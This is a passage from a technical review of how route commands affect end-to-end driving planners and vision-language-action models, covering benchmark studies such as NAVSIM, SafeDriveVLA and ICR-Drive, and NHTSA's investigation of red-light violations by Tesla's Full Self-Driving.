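| Hydra-MDP | 69.6 → 74.8 | 91.4 → 88.3 | 63.8 → 66.5 |
| NaviHydra | 73.9 → 87.6 | 91.4 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 77.5 |

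Every planner followed more commands but drove worse. For SSR, the loss in driving quality outweighed the gain in command following. TransFuser's no-collision score fell sharply, from 96.7 to 88.8.

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of turning, which needs tighter margins than driving straight. The test scenes did not change, so the retrained planners presumably now attempt turns they used to skip. The substitute expert paths may also have contributed. SSR and TransFuser, which output one path directly, lost 7.0 and 10.8 points, while the two scoring planners lost 3.1 and 3.4. TransFuser's comparison is less controlled than the others because its "before" figures come from the officially released network.

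Adding scenes alone did little for NaviHydra. The version trained with the added scenes but no NAVI loss complied with 64.8% of commands, compared with 73.9% for the version with the loss but not the scenes. But Hydra-MDP gained five points from the scenes without any such loss. Both the data and the loss seem to matter, and their relative importance depends on the planner.

### The signal for the newly commanded lane

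Suppose the recorded driver goes straight through a green light while the arrow for the left-turn lane is red. NavControl can add the command "turn left" to this scene, in which case the planner should stop at the line.

The labels do not require this. The PDM score that Wu and colleagues use has no term for signals, as *NAVSIM* acknowledges, and NAVI concerns only the route. A path that turns through the red arrow into a gap in the traffic can therefore get the maximum score. A path that stops at the line might cover 30% of the reference distance and score (5 + 1.5 + 2) / 12, or 0.71. The path through the red light would then become the expert's path for that command. If the reference planner also waits at the light, the two paths could tie because progress is capped at 1, but the scoring would still not favour waiting.

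NaviHydra's scoring of candidates has the same gap. A candidate that runs a red light is penalized if it would collide with cross traffic, but only one of the seven scores, the imitation score, could directly reflect what drivers do at red, and it has the lowest weight, 0.01.

So training on NavControl could turn one failure into another. A planner that used to ignore "turn left" and drive on at green might now obey the command and enter the junction on red. The published results include no count of red-light violations, so we don't know whether this happens. NAVSIM may also contain few of the relevant scenes. Its designers removed scenes in which holding speed and direction scored above 0.8, mostly those where the car was stationary or driving fast and steadily. This presumably removed most scenes of the car waiting at a red light, which a planner could have used to learn to wait.

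The missing check is hard to add because the signal states were inferred from how people drove. NAVSIM's recordings come from nuPlan, a dataset described in *Towards learning-based planning* by Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), who took vehicles crossing the junction in a given direction to imply green and vehicles slowing or standing in the approach lane to imply red. A lane with no observed road users, such as an empty left-turn lane, therefore has no label, and an alternative command can easily send the car into one. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports that NAVSIM's annotations give a signal's state but not its precise position, so anyone who wants to teach a planner to look at the right light has to reconstruct the positions first.

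The benchmark's second version does score traffic lights. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) made compliance a factor of 0 or 1, so a detected violation reduces the whole score to 0. But according to *CodeWAM* (2026), the check covers only the red-light regions that the evaluator represents. A car that ran a red light in an unlabeled lane would presumably pass.

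Two other features of the second version work better for recorded routes than for alternative ones. Cao and colleagues waive a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, so that faulty labels don't count against the planner. But if that driver lawfully turned right on red, the waiver would apparently also excuse a planner that was told to go straight and ran the light. The second version also tests planners on artificial camera views, all near where the recorded driver ended up and at most 2 m to either side. A planner that obeys a different command ends up on another street, where there are no views.

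A simple precaution would be to exclude alternative commands whose lane has no known signal and score the rest with the traffic-light factor.

### Random commands and richer directions

In April 2026, Hua and colleagues instead corrupted the command and kept the recorded route as the standard. TransFuser's PDM score was 84.0 with the original commands, 84.4 with no command, 84.7 with random commands, and between 84.2 and 84.4 with the same command in every scene.

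Hua and colleagues conclude that such planners do not really understand navigation and find it paradoxical that removing the command improves the score. The improvement is probably noise, since *NAVSIM* lists three training runs of TransFuser that differ only in random seed and scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. Hua and colleagues' figures for the original commands also match one of those runs on every measure, so they may come from a different series of experiments than the other figures.

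The result is stronger evidence about the benchmark than about the network. Hua and colleagues kept the training settings identical, which suggests that they retrained TransFuser for each condition. A network trained on random commands learns to ignore them and rely on the scene, which does not hurt its performance on this test. The released TransFuser does use its command to some extent, since it followed 67.5% of commands in Wu and colleagues' test, well above the 43% that a planner could reach by copying the recorded manoeuvre.

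Hua and colleagues combine turn-by-turn text with route points and call this sequential navigation guidance. The points lie up to 40 m ahead, and they add noise to the points to imitate positioning errors. They compared different versions using their planner, SNG-VLA, which scored 86.1 with ordinary commands.

| Route points | PDM score without text | PDM score with text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 86.4 |
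| 2 points, 20 m apart | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| 4 points, 10 m apart | 87.7 | 88.2 |
| 8 points, 5 m apart | 87.2 | 87.6 |

Adding a command raised the score by 0.2 points over no route input, and the best combination of route inputs raised it by 2.3. More route points were not always better, because a dense line constrains the planner too much when it has to steer around an obstacle.

Part of the gain from the text could come from leaked timing, because the text includes an estimate of how long the current action will last. Hua and colleagues calculated that estimate from the car's recorded future path and its speed at the time. The comparison also used only recorded routes, so it shows that a richer description helps a planner along the usual route, but not that the planner would take an unusual one.

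A closed-loop test on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator does not rely on recordings. SNG-VLA succeeded on 35.9% of the routes, compared with 16.4% for UniAD, which receives commands, and 35.0% for another planner, DriveTransformer. The three networks differ in much more than their route input.

### When the route input is too strong

Planners can easily ignore a command, but they can also rely too heavily on a target point and steer straight at it. Jaeger and colleagues call this the target-point shortcut. They forced cars out of their lane in CARLA and examined the paths that two well-known networks planned. Both networks planned paths toward the nearest target point, although neither had trained on such a position.

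The design of TransFuser made the shortcut worse. The network built a top-down map of features from its sensor data and averaged it over all positions before planning a path. Averaging discards most of the information about where things are, which leaves the target point, given as exact coordinates, as the most precise spatial clue. In one night-time scene, the network mapped the road correctly but still planned a path into the opposing lane.

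Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, which can look up features by position. Route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Training on images from a shifted and rotated camera, which taught the network to recover from steering errors, reduced these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre. The same images barely helped the version that received commands, which still completed 54% of its routes. In towns it had not trained on, the final network, TransFuser++, ran 0.04 red lights per kilometre, compared with 0.20 for TransFuser. TransFuser++ also had more data, longer training and a separate output for speed, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the weaker shortcut alone.

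Nguyen and colleagues found in 2025 that TransFuser++ still took the shortcut despite the better use of the map. They attribute this to two other features of the design. A single target point gives too little information about a manoeuvre such as a lane change, so the model resorts to driving straight at the point. The point also entered the network late, in a small recurrent unit after the main decoder, where it could hardly interact with the sensor data.

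The planner TransFuser v6 drops the recurrent unit and feeds the target point into the decoder together with the sensor features. The planner also receives the previous and next target points. The table shows the driving score on two sets of CARLA routes. This score is the share of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

| | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
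| TransFuser++, new expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Recurrent unit removed | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Nguyen and colleagues got their biggest gain on the longer Longest6 routes by restricting the expert program to what the planner's own sensors could detect, a change unrelated to navigation. For example, the expert stopped only for traffic lights in the camera's view, because a planner cannot learn to stop for a light it never sees. The extra target points clearly helped only on Bench2Drive, since the gain from them on Longest6 was smaller than the variation between training runs.

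When the target point had less influence on the car, infractions generally became rarer, but the car strayed from its route more often because it no longer steered back sharply to the next point after an error.

The new design also changes how a route could affect the car at a red light. In TransFuser++, the target point influenced only the steering, not the speed, so an unfamiliar target could pull the car into the wrong lane but could not directly make it go. Nguyen and colleagues consider this separation a flaw because the speed no longer suits the steering when the car is off the route. In version 6, the target point is one of the inputs to the whole plan, so an unfamiliar one could in principle affect whether the car waits. Their tests on complete routes showed no sign of this, but they did not change the target while the car was stopped at a red light.

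## Driving models told to make a manoeuvre that the scene makes unsafe

Nguyen and colleagues never changed a car's target while it was waiting at a red light. A passenger who can talk to the car might do so by saying "turn left now", which is a reasonable instruction at a green arrow but a dangerous one at a red arrow.

Older driving software used a rule-based behaviour planner to decide whether the car could start a manoeuvre yet. The planner applied hand-written rules to the route and the detected traffic lights, pedestrians and vehicles. At a red light, a planned left turn affected which lane the car waited in, but the rules kept the car behind the line until green. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeDriveVLA* that an end-to-end network has no such step. It has to learn from recorded driving when to follow a route instruction at once and when to delay or drop it.

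### Driving models that accept sentences

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) make this harder to learn. A VLA is first trained on large amounts of text and images, then on driving data to output the car's movements. Its route intention can therefore be given as any sentence, whereas earlier planners took one of a few fixed commands.

Carmakers have begun putting such models in the cars they sell. Xie and colleagues cite Li Auto, which has deployed a VLA in customers' cars, and NVIDIA, which is bringing its Alpamayo model to the Mercedes-Benz CLA. XPENG started the full rollout of its second-generation VLA on 22 September 2026, with a smaller version for cars with less computing power, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026).

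Passengers in a car with a VLA can't necessarily order any manoeuvre they like. In the *DriveAction* test set (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which comes from Li Auto's production-level cars, the instructions come from the car's own navigation system.

### SimLingo's training on alternative futures

Xie and colleagues mainly compare their model with SimLingo, a VLA that drives in CARLA from camera images. Its developers, Renz, Chen and colleagues, worried in *SimLingo* (2025) that a model's text might not match its driving. For example, the text might describe a red light while the planned path has the car speeding up.

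They also saw that adding instructions to recordings afterwards teaches a model little about heeding them. This is the one-command-per-scene fault that Wu and colleagues found in NAVSIM. Renz and colleagues' answer was to give the same scene several instructions, each with its own path:

1. They took a recorded moment from CARLA, with the positions and speeds of the other road users.
2. They computed a new path for the car, for example at a different speed, into another lane or towards an object.
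3. They replayed the other road users' recorded movements and checked whether the car would hit anything.
4. They attached an instruction that matched the new path, and a label for whether it was safe to carry out.

Some of the new paths ran onto the pavement, into traffic cones or over stop lines. When a switch in the model's input is on, the model has to predict the requested path, even if that path ends in a collision, and when the switch is off, it has to reject unsafe instructions. Renz and colleagues call the method Action Dreaming because the car never drives the dangerous paths.

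In open-loop tests, SimLingo carried out 73% of such instructions on average, compared with under 30% for a version trained only on CARLA's built-in commands. The test's five kinds of instruction covered speed, lane changes and objects, but not turns at junctions, so the result provides little evidence about a red light combined with a new turn.

### Why following and safety need a joint test

Driving models need to be tested both on following instructions and on refusing dangerous ones, because a model could do very well on the first test by obeying every instruction and on the second by ignoring every instruction. Xie and colleagues compare this to the requirement that chatbots be both helpful and harmless.

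Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion from safety engineering in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their safety case for SimLingo has separate goals for rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones. Their examples of risky requests include turning, overtaking and what to do at a yellow light. The paper sets out the argument's structure but leaves most of the testing to others.

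*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a safety score can be on its own. It started each model twice from the same scene with opposite but safe instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight". A model that always turns left succeeds half the time but never completes a pair. Six VLAs drove 64 such pairs in CARLA, each in three wordings, and succeeded in 118 individual runs. In 110 of those (93.2%), the same model failed the opposite instruction. SimLingo and Alpamayo 1.5 did best, and each completed only two of 192 pairs (1.04%).

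In scenes reconstructed from real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 never collided or left the road, but it completed none of the 30 pairs. You et al. also tested six cases in which the literal request was unsafe or impossible. LMDrive, an older VLA, stayed safe in five of them but gave the right response in only two. Across all six models, 24 trials called for a safe alternative to the request, and no model produced one. Six cases are too few to rank the models, but they show that a car can avoid the danger without doing anything useful for the passenger.

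### A benchmark where every instruction is safe

Xie and colleagues built one benchmark for following instructions and another for instructions that conflict with the scene, and ran the same models on both. The instruction-following benchmark has 210 routes in CARLA, with all other traffic removed and every light forced to green, so there was no good reason for a model to depart from its instructions. Each route starts with a target speed, followed by a series of turns, lane changes and similar manoeuvres. In the language version, the model receives its route instructions only as a sentence.

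The table gives the share of language instructions that each model followed. A turn counts as correct if the car ends up within 15 m of the intended place, and a lane change counts as correct if the car has settled in the intended lane by the last fifth of the stretch. SimLingo appears three times because a tag in its input can set it to prioritise instructions or safety. The last column also includes instructions to follow the road.

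| | Left turn | Right turn | Straight on | Lane change left | Lane change right | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 83.6% | 80.4% | 45.9% | 0% | 0% | 52.4% |
| SimLingo, instructions first | 89.1% | 82.3% | 49.4% | 0% | 0% | 55.6% |
| SimLingo, safety first | 92.7% | 84.3% | 50.6% | 0% | 0% | 55.6% |
| SafeDriveVLA | 92.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% | 63.6% | 72.4% | 83.0% |

SimLingo completed no lane changes in closed-loop tests, although it had succeeded in 83% of them in open-loop tests. In a closed-loop test, the car has to continue the manoeuvre for several seconds, through positions that result from its own driving. Xie and colleagues take this gap as a reason to measure instruction following only in closed loop.

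The scoring probably makes the gap look a little worse than it is. Once a model fails a manoeuvre, every later manoeuvre on that route also counts as failed, and on many routes the lane changes come after a turn. But SimLingo made more than 80% of its turns, so this can hardly explain a score of zero on lane changes.

ORION, a VLA that takes only fixed commands, followed 87.8% of them, a higher overall rate than SafeDriveVLA's. SimLingo followed fixed commands more often (73.6%) than sentences, but even with fixed commands it made only 15.2% of the left lane changes and 6.9% of the right lane changes it was told to make.

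### Unsafe instructions in closed loop

The conflict benchmark has 150 routes adapted from Bench2Drive, five for each of 30 kinds of hazard. For each route, Xie and colleagues wrote an unsafe instruction by hand and timed it to arrive with the hazard. For example, the car is told to speed up to 15 m/s as a pedestrian crosses the road. Five routes involve a turn at a red light, with instructions such as "make a left turn, do not stop".

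| | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Collisions | Traffic violations | Left the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 72.8 | 36.7% | 66 | 60 | 18 |
| SimLingo, instructions first | 56.3 | 12.7% | 166 | 57 | 32 |
| SimLingo, safety first | 72.8 | 38.0% | 60 | 61 | 11 |
| SafeDriveVLA | 85.9 | 67.3% | 38 | 9 | 4 |

The safety tag made hardly any difference to SimLingo, while the instruction tag more than doubled its collisions. SafeDriveVLA had 38 collisions, compared with 60 for the safest version of SimLingo, and far fewer traffic violations.

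The traffic-violation column presumably combines red lights, stop signs and similar offences. Only five routes are built around a red light, so most of SimLingo's violations probably happened on other routes. The fall from 61 to 9 is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether red-light violations fell.

Many of the unsafe instructions contain "without stopping" or "ignoring other factors", and a model might treat such phrases as odd whatever the scene looks like. Xie and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the danger depends on the scene, since a request for 15 m/s is fine on an open highway. Giving the models the same instructions in harmless scenes would show whether they judge an instruction by the scene.

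### Unsafe commands in recorded scenes

For real camera images, Xie and colleagues selected 300 scenes from NAVSIM and replaced the original command with "turn left" or "turn right". In 174 of them, carrying out the command would take the car off the drivable area or into the oncoming lane, and in the other 126 it would cause a collision. They tested four existing VLAs. (They left out SafeDriveVLA, which had learned to drive only in CARLA and uses a single camera view.)

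AutoVLA's PDM score fell the most, from 88.2 with original commands to 70.7 with conflicting ones. DriveVLA-W0 fell from 87.0 to 76.9, ReCogDrive from 90.5 to 81.7 and CuriousVLA from 90.6 to 84.4.

Xie and colleagues' figures suggest that these models often don't fully carry out unsafe commands, although the paper concludes that they follow navigation signals blindly. Every one of the 300 commands would have caused a failure if the model had carried it out in full. AutoVLA, the worst of the four models, left the drivable area in 21% of scenes, and its collision score implies at-fault collisions in at most 13%. It can therefore have fully obeyed at most about a third of the commands. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that planners often ignore safe commands too.

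Part of the drop came from lower progress, which can also result from a car hesitating. Red-light violations did not contribute to the drop because the PDM score does not account for traffic lights.

### Strict, cautious and fallback

SafeDriveVLA's remedy starts with the training data. Given the same lane-change command and a similar view, the expert changes lanes at once in one recording because the lane is clear, but waits for a passing car in another. Ordinary cloning gives the model only the two paths, so the model has to infer that the expert chose each one by first judging whether the manoeuvre was safe.

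Xie and colleagues therefore gave every recorded frame one of three labels, which they call compliance modes:

- Strict means that the expert carried out the command immediately.
- Cautious means that the expert followed it only partly or slowly, for example while giving way.
- Fallback means that the expert overrode it, usually by stopping or staying put.

Simple rules assign the labels based on the next 2.5 seconds of the expert's path. For a turn, they compare the distance driven with the greatest distance the car could have covered. If that maximum is 20 m, a car that drives 14 m or more is labelled "strict", one that drives less than 2 m is labelled "fallback", and anything in between is "cautious". A car that waits at a red light with the command "turn left" is therefore labelled "fallback". In a sample of the training data, half of the left-turn frames were labelled "fallback".

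The trained network first outputs a mode and then a movement that matches it. Because the mode is one of three distinct choices, the network is less likely to blend waiting and going.

Like the types in Igl and colleagues' traffic-light example, these labels come from the recorded future. The important difference is that SafeDriveVLA has to predict the mode from what it can see, for each new plan, instead of being given one when it drives. The labels may still leak a little information about the future. If the light turns green half a second after a frame, the expert may cover 4 of the possible 20 m, and the frame is labelled "cautious" even though it still shows a red light.

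On 600 frames it had not trained on, the model chose the same mode as the rules 90.2% of the time. Agreement was lowest on left turns, at 77%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to unprotected turns, where the strict and cautious modes are hard to tell apart.

In one demonstration, the car has the command "turn left" and faces a red light, and the model correctly predicts the "fallback" mode. The researchers then forced each mode in turn and sampled 12 movements for each. Under "fallback" the car stayed where it was, under "cautious" it crept closer to the junction, and under "strict" it drove forward. So the network has learned to connect red lights with waiting, at least in this scene, but a wrong mode would be enough to set the car moving.

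### Predicting what obedience would lead to

The second part of the remedy is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop if the car moves in a certain way. Most driving world models predict the result of the movement that the expert made or the planner proposes. This one predicts what would happen if the car simply did as it was told:

1. The system matches the words of the instruction to one of six basic commands, such as "turn left".
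2. It looks up a standard path for that command, averaged from 20,000 training paths. (The researchers set the lane-change paths by hand, because the average one barely moved sideways.)
3. The world model predicts the scene at five moments over the next 2.5 seconds, as if the car were driving the standard path. It works with a compressed description of the camera image and does not draw pictures.
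4. The driving network receives these predictions together with the current image and the instruction, and chooses a mode and a movement.

To check that the predictions contain useful information, Xie and colleagues trained a classifier to detect hazards in the compressed descriptions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 to 0.74 on the predicted scenes, compared with 0.63 to 0.68 when given only the starting scene and 0.72 to 0.79 when given what really happened. The world model predicts some hazards, but this classifier was far from reliable even with the true future.

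### What each part contributes

The ablations compare three versions of the same network. The baseline has neither modes nor a world model.

| | Instructions followed | Driving score under conflict | Collisions | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.1% | 79.2 | 46 | 47 |
| With modes | 59.8% | 87.3 | 40 | 10 |
| With modes and world model | 83.0% | 85.9 | 38 | 9 |

The modes account for nearly all of the fall in traffic violations, from 47 to 10, but for less of the fall in collisions. SafeDriveVLA had 22 fewer collisions than the safest SimLingo, but the baseline already had 14 fewer. The baseline differs from SimLingo in its underlying language model and in how it outputs movements.

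The world model did little for safety but greatly improved instruction following. Xie and colleagues' explanation is that the version with modes alone was too cautious, and that predicting the result of following an instruction helps the model determine when it is safe to go ahead. That may be right, but the baseline, which had no modes to make it cautious, still completed only 12% of left and 21% of right lane changes. The standard path may also help by giving the network a clearer command. Without the world model, the network has to interpret the sentence itself, whereas with it, a simple word match has already reduced the sentence to one of six manoeuvres. Results got worse when the researchers replaced the standard path with a continuation of the car's current movement, but this removed both the clear command and the useful prediction, so it doesn't separate the two explanations.

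A prediction of the next 2.5 seconds should help least at a red light with an empty junction. If nothing is coming, the predicted left turn looks harmless, and the only reason to wait is the light. The model has to learn to wait from the "fallback" labels. This is consistent with the results, where the world model only reduced traffic violations from 10 to 9.

With five times as much training data, the baseline's driving score under conflict rose from 70.6 to 79.2, but the share of instructions it followed fell from 65.3% to 55.1%.

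SafeDriveVLA follows speed instructions poorly. On the routes without traffic, it missed the instructed speed by 4.28 m/s on average, compared with 1.44 m/s for SimLingo. The standard paths contain no information about the requested speed, and the modes make the model drive more cautiously. The poor speed-following weakens the joint test somewhat, because the instruction-following score leaves speed out, while many of the unsafe instructions tell the car to speed up. A model that tends not to follow speed instructions would look safe on those routes even if it had not detected the danger.

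Xie and colleagues also tested deliberately harmful instructions on 15 routes, where SafeDriveVLA's driving score fell about half as much as SimLingo's. They acknowledge that the world model can be wrong and that their method does not formally guarantee safety.

### The same route in other words

All these tests assume that the model understands the instruction. Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) tested this assumption in *ICR-Drive* by changing only the instructions. They took routes from a CARLA benchmark for language-guided driving and kept the map, weather, traffic and random seed the same. For each route, they wrote 32 variants of the instructions. Eight reworded the original, eight made it vague ("make a turn up ahead"), eight added typing errors or odd capitals, and eight contradicted it ("ignore the navigation and turn right").

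The table gives the driving scores of LMDrive and BEVDriver, a related model with a top-down map of its surroundings, on a set of short routes and on the full benchmark.

| | LMDrive, short | BEVDriver, short | LMDrive, full | BEVDriver, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.40 | 70.20 | 35.63 | 48.90 |
| Reworded | 55.46 | 61.22 | 40.75 | 43.31 |
| Vague | 55.22 | 60.44 | 28.54 | 31.25 |
| Typing errors | 56.03 | 69.67 | 45.07 | 42.78 |
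| Contradictory | 36.76 | 37.70 | 31.24 | 34.65 |

On the short routes, rewording alone lowered LMDrive's score by 15 points, and contradictory directions roughly halved both models' scores. On the full benchmark, LMDrive did better with rewordings and typing errors than with the original text. Hamid and colleagues interpret this as instability, since the task had not changed. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

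Results depended heavily on the exact wording, even within one category. When GPT-4o wrote the variants, contradictory directions lowered BEVDriver's score by 13 points on the short routes instead of 33, but vague ones lowered LMDrive's by 34 instead of 15. You et al. found the same fragility, with no model completing both halves of a CARLA pair in all three wordings.

The model can lose points without making a mistake. The instruction "Make a turn up ahead" no longer includes the direction of the turn. A car that obeys "ignore the navigation and turn right" loses points for leaving its route even if the turn is lawful and safe, so the test measures which instruction the car follows rather than whether it recognises danger.

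The infraction scores are even harder to interpret. When Hamid and colleagues reworded the instructions on the full benchmark, BEVDriver's infraction score improved from 0.820 to 0.957 (1 means no infractions), but the share of the route it completed fell from 59.7% to 45.2%. A car that completes less of its route passes fewer traffic lights, so it has fewer chances to run one.

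## Red-light violations on public roads and what is known of their causes

When a car runs a red light on a public road, outsiders usually learn where it happened and sometimes whether the driving software was on. They almost never learn what route the software was following. Road incidents are therefore much weaker evidence about causes than simulation experiments, in which researchers know both the model's route and the colour of the light.

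The US safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has collected dozens of reports about Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). The system steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets, but the human driver must supervise it and remains responsible for obeying traffic lights.

### The reports about Tesla

NHTSA's investigation, opened on 7 October 2025, covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025), counts 58 reports, which include 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Forty-four of the reports are complaints, and the rest are media reports and the crash reports that carmakers must file when a driver-assistance system was on shortly before impact.

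| | Crash reports | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light not obeyed, or signal wrongly detected or displayed | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Car entered or tried to enter opposing lanes, or crossed a double yellow line | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Car went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

(The cells add up to 58 only by coincidence, since some reports appear in more than one row and others in none.)

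Some of the complaints in the top row may concern only a wrong signal on the car's screen, so the row may include fewer than 25 violations. The six crash reports are clearer. In each, a Tesla with FSD engaged approached a red light, entered the junction and was involved in a crash with other vehicles there. Four of the crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars appear to have stopped completely, then driven on while the light was still red.

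Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked on these with the state's police and transportation authority and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action to address the problem there, but the document doesn't describe the action.

These reports can't be used to calculate a violation rate. A driver who brakes in time may never file a complaint, and a car that runs a red light through an empty junction produces no crash report. Tesla's *Article 39*, part of the company's case for approval in Europe, states that owners have driven over 6.5 billion miles with FSD. Dividing the 58 reports by that distance could therefore understate the rate.

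### Tesla's replies and the state of the case

By 3 December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, or 80 in all, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla. (Newsday described the 62 complaints as an increase from 58 incidents, but 58 was the earlier total for all kinds of report. Complaints alone had risen from 44.)

The letter is the best public guide to what NHTSA wants to know. For every crash, Tesla has to provide a timeline that begins 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should show how the software classified the signals facing the car or along its intended path, whether that classification was correct, and whether it conflicted with the map. Tesla also has to state the movement and target lane the software planned, and how the driver used the pedals and steering wheel. Other questions cover the map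 version at the location and Tesla's view of the cause. NHTSA does not ask for the route input by name, but it does demand vehicle data logs, which may contain it.

The answers were due on 19 January 2026. Tesla asked for more time at least four times, and NHTSA agreed each time. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 15 January, gives Tesla's main reason. A keyword search had returned many records unrelated to traffic violations, and staff still had to check 8,313 records by hand, at about 300 a day. After that, Tesla expected to process ten incidents a week.

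In February NHTSA moved the deadline for vehicle logs, crash-recorder data and video to 9 March. Electrek (2026) already saw a pattern of delays that month. In early March NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to hand over its own tests and a list of software changes, and agreed to limit these to FSD (Supervised), excluding the older beta. In a memo dated 20 March, it set a final deadline of 17 April for the crash timelines. Where the agreed data did not exist, Tesla was to write a detailed narrative instead.

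Neither Tesla's answers nor any conclusion by NHTSA appears to have become public by early December 2026. There is also no sign of a recall in this case, though Insurance Journal (2025) noted at the outset that one could follow. Electrek reported that a separate investigation, into FSD's performance in poor visibility, moved to the next stage in March 2026. That investigation concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA, and its progress is not evidence about red-light violations.

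Tesla's general defence, as Newsday summarises it, is that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. Many drivers have replied that the car gave no warning. As part of its investigation, NHTSA is examining whether FSD acts too suddenly for anyone to supervise it. Settling whether drivers could have intervened would not explain why the car drove on.

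### The route as an input to Tesla's network

A route can override a red light inside a network only if the network receives the route as an input. In its release notes for version 14 of FSD, printed by Electrek (2025), Tesla said it had added "navigation and routing into the vision-based neural network" to handle blocked roads and detours in real time. Notes from March 2026, collected in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5* (2026), repeat the line for version 14.1.4. Tesla's engineers have also described navigation as one of the inputs to a single large network, along with camera video, maps and the car's own motion.

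Version 14 began reaching customers late on 6 October 2025, hours before NHTSA opened its case. The six red-light crashes in the opening document therefore almost certainly involved earlier versions.

This doesn't rule out the route as a cause of those crashes. Earlier versions also followed the navigation system's directions. The route may already have been an input to the network, or a separate program may have used it to choose among the network's proposals. Version 14 may also have changed something else, by letting the network help choose the route when a road is blocked. The notes show that routing was inside the network by October 2025, but not when the network first received a route.

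Tesla's description of its training also fits the models discussed so far. In *Article 39*, Tesla writes that the network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", and lists a good command of traffic rules and signals among the "emergent properties" of that learning. If so, the network learned to wait at red at least partly from recordings, and this behaviour could fail on an unfamiliar route. The network is no longer trained only by imitation, however. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) lists an upgraded reinforcement learning stage for version 14.3.4, released in June 2026. Tesla does not mention in its notes whether that stage penalises red-light violations.

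### Four explanations and what each predicts

A car may run a red light because it gets the colour wrong or reads the wrong light, such as a green arrow for the neighbouring lane. If this is the cause, the car's log should show green, or no signal, at the moment it moved, and violations should cluster at lights that are dim, partly hidden or hard to match to a lane.

The model may instead have learned to run red lights from human drivers. Some drivers roll through right turns, creep over the line or set off early when the cross traffic stops, and a model that imitates them will sometimes do the same. In that case, the log should record the light as red, and the violations should resemble those of human drivers. The model could also have learned the error from lawful driving. Right turns on red are usually legal after a full stop, so recordings contain many examples of drivers stopping and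 then going on red. A model that made too little use of its route could do the same when turning left or going straight.

If the cause were instead a map or route error, different cars using the same map version should fail at the same place, and correcting the map should end the failures. The map might assign a light to the wrong lane or omit it, or the navigation system might route the car through a turn that the junction doesn't allow.

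Finally, the route intention may override the signal, so that the car crosses the line even though the software has correctly identified a red light for its lane. If this is the cause, violations should be more common on routes that recorded drivers rarely took from that lane, and perhaps just after the navigation system has changed the route. The car should also wait if given a different route at the same moment.

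| | Signal state in the log | Where violations repeat | With another route that also faces red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread signal | Green or missing | Lights that are hard to see or to match to a lane | Usually still goes |
| Human habit | Red | Wherever recorded drivers did the same | Goes if drivers also did so on that route |
| Map or route error | Camera and map may disagree | One place, one map version | Depends on whether the error affects that route |
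| Route override | Red | On unusual routes | Waits |

The last column can mislead on its own, because the route may also determine which light the software reads. Suppose the left-turn and through signals are both red and only the right-turn arrow is green. A car routed left might mistake the green arrow for its own signal and go. The same car routed straight might read the red through signal correctly and wait. Changing the route would have stopped the car, but the cause would still be a misread signal. Only a log showing that the software read red for the correct lane can establish that the route overrode the signal.

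### What the public record can tell apart

Some of the complaints about Tesla describe the car's screen showing the wrong signal, which suggests that the system misread the light in at least those cases. But the screen is imperfect evidence, because a network can have one output that draws the traffic light for the driver and another that moves the car, and the two can disagree. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla about this kind of conflict.

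A car that comes to a full stop at a red light has probably detected it, so a failure to detect any signal is unlikely. But all four explanations remain possible in some form, because a car can also misread a light while it waits, for example when the arrow for the next lane turns green.

The repeated failures in Joppa suggest a local cause, such as a map error or a confusing set of lights. Tesla's ability to address the problem at that one junction also fits a local cause. But if many Tesla drivers take the same unusual route through the junction, an override would repeat there too. Tesla might also have fixed the problem with extra training examples instead of a new map.

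The reports about turn lanes are the closest thing in the file to a conflict between route and scene. A car that goes straight from a left-turn lane might be following its route after ending up in the wrong lane, or it might just as easily have missed the markings. NHTSA has not published which lane the route required.

Neither NHTSA nor Tesla appears to have publicly attributed a red-light violation to route conditioning, and none of the press reports cited here does so. The public record doesn't rule it out either, because no published document includes the route input at the time of a violation.

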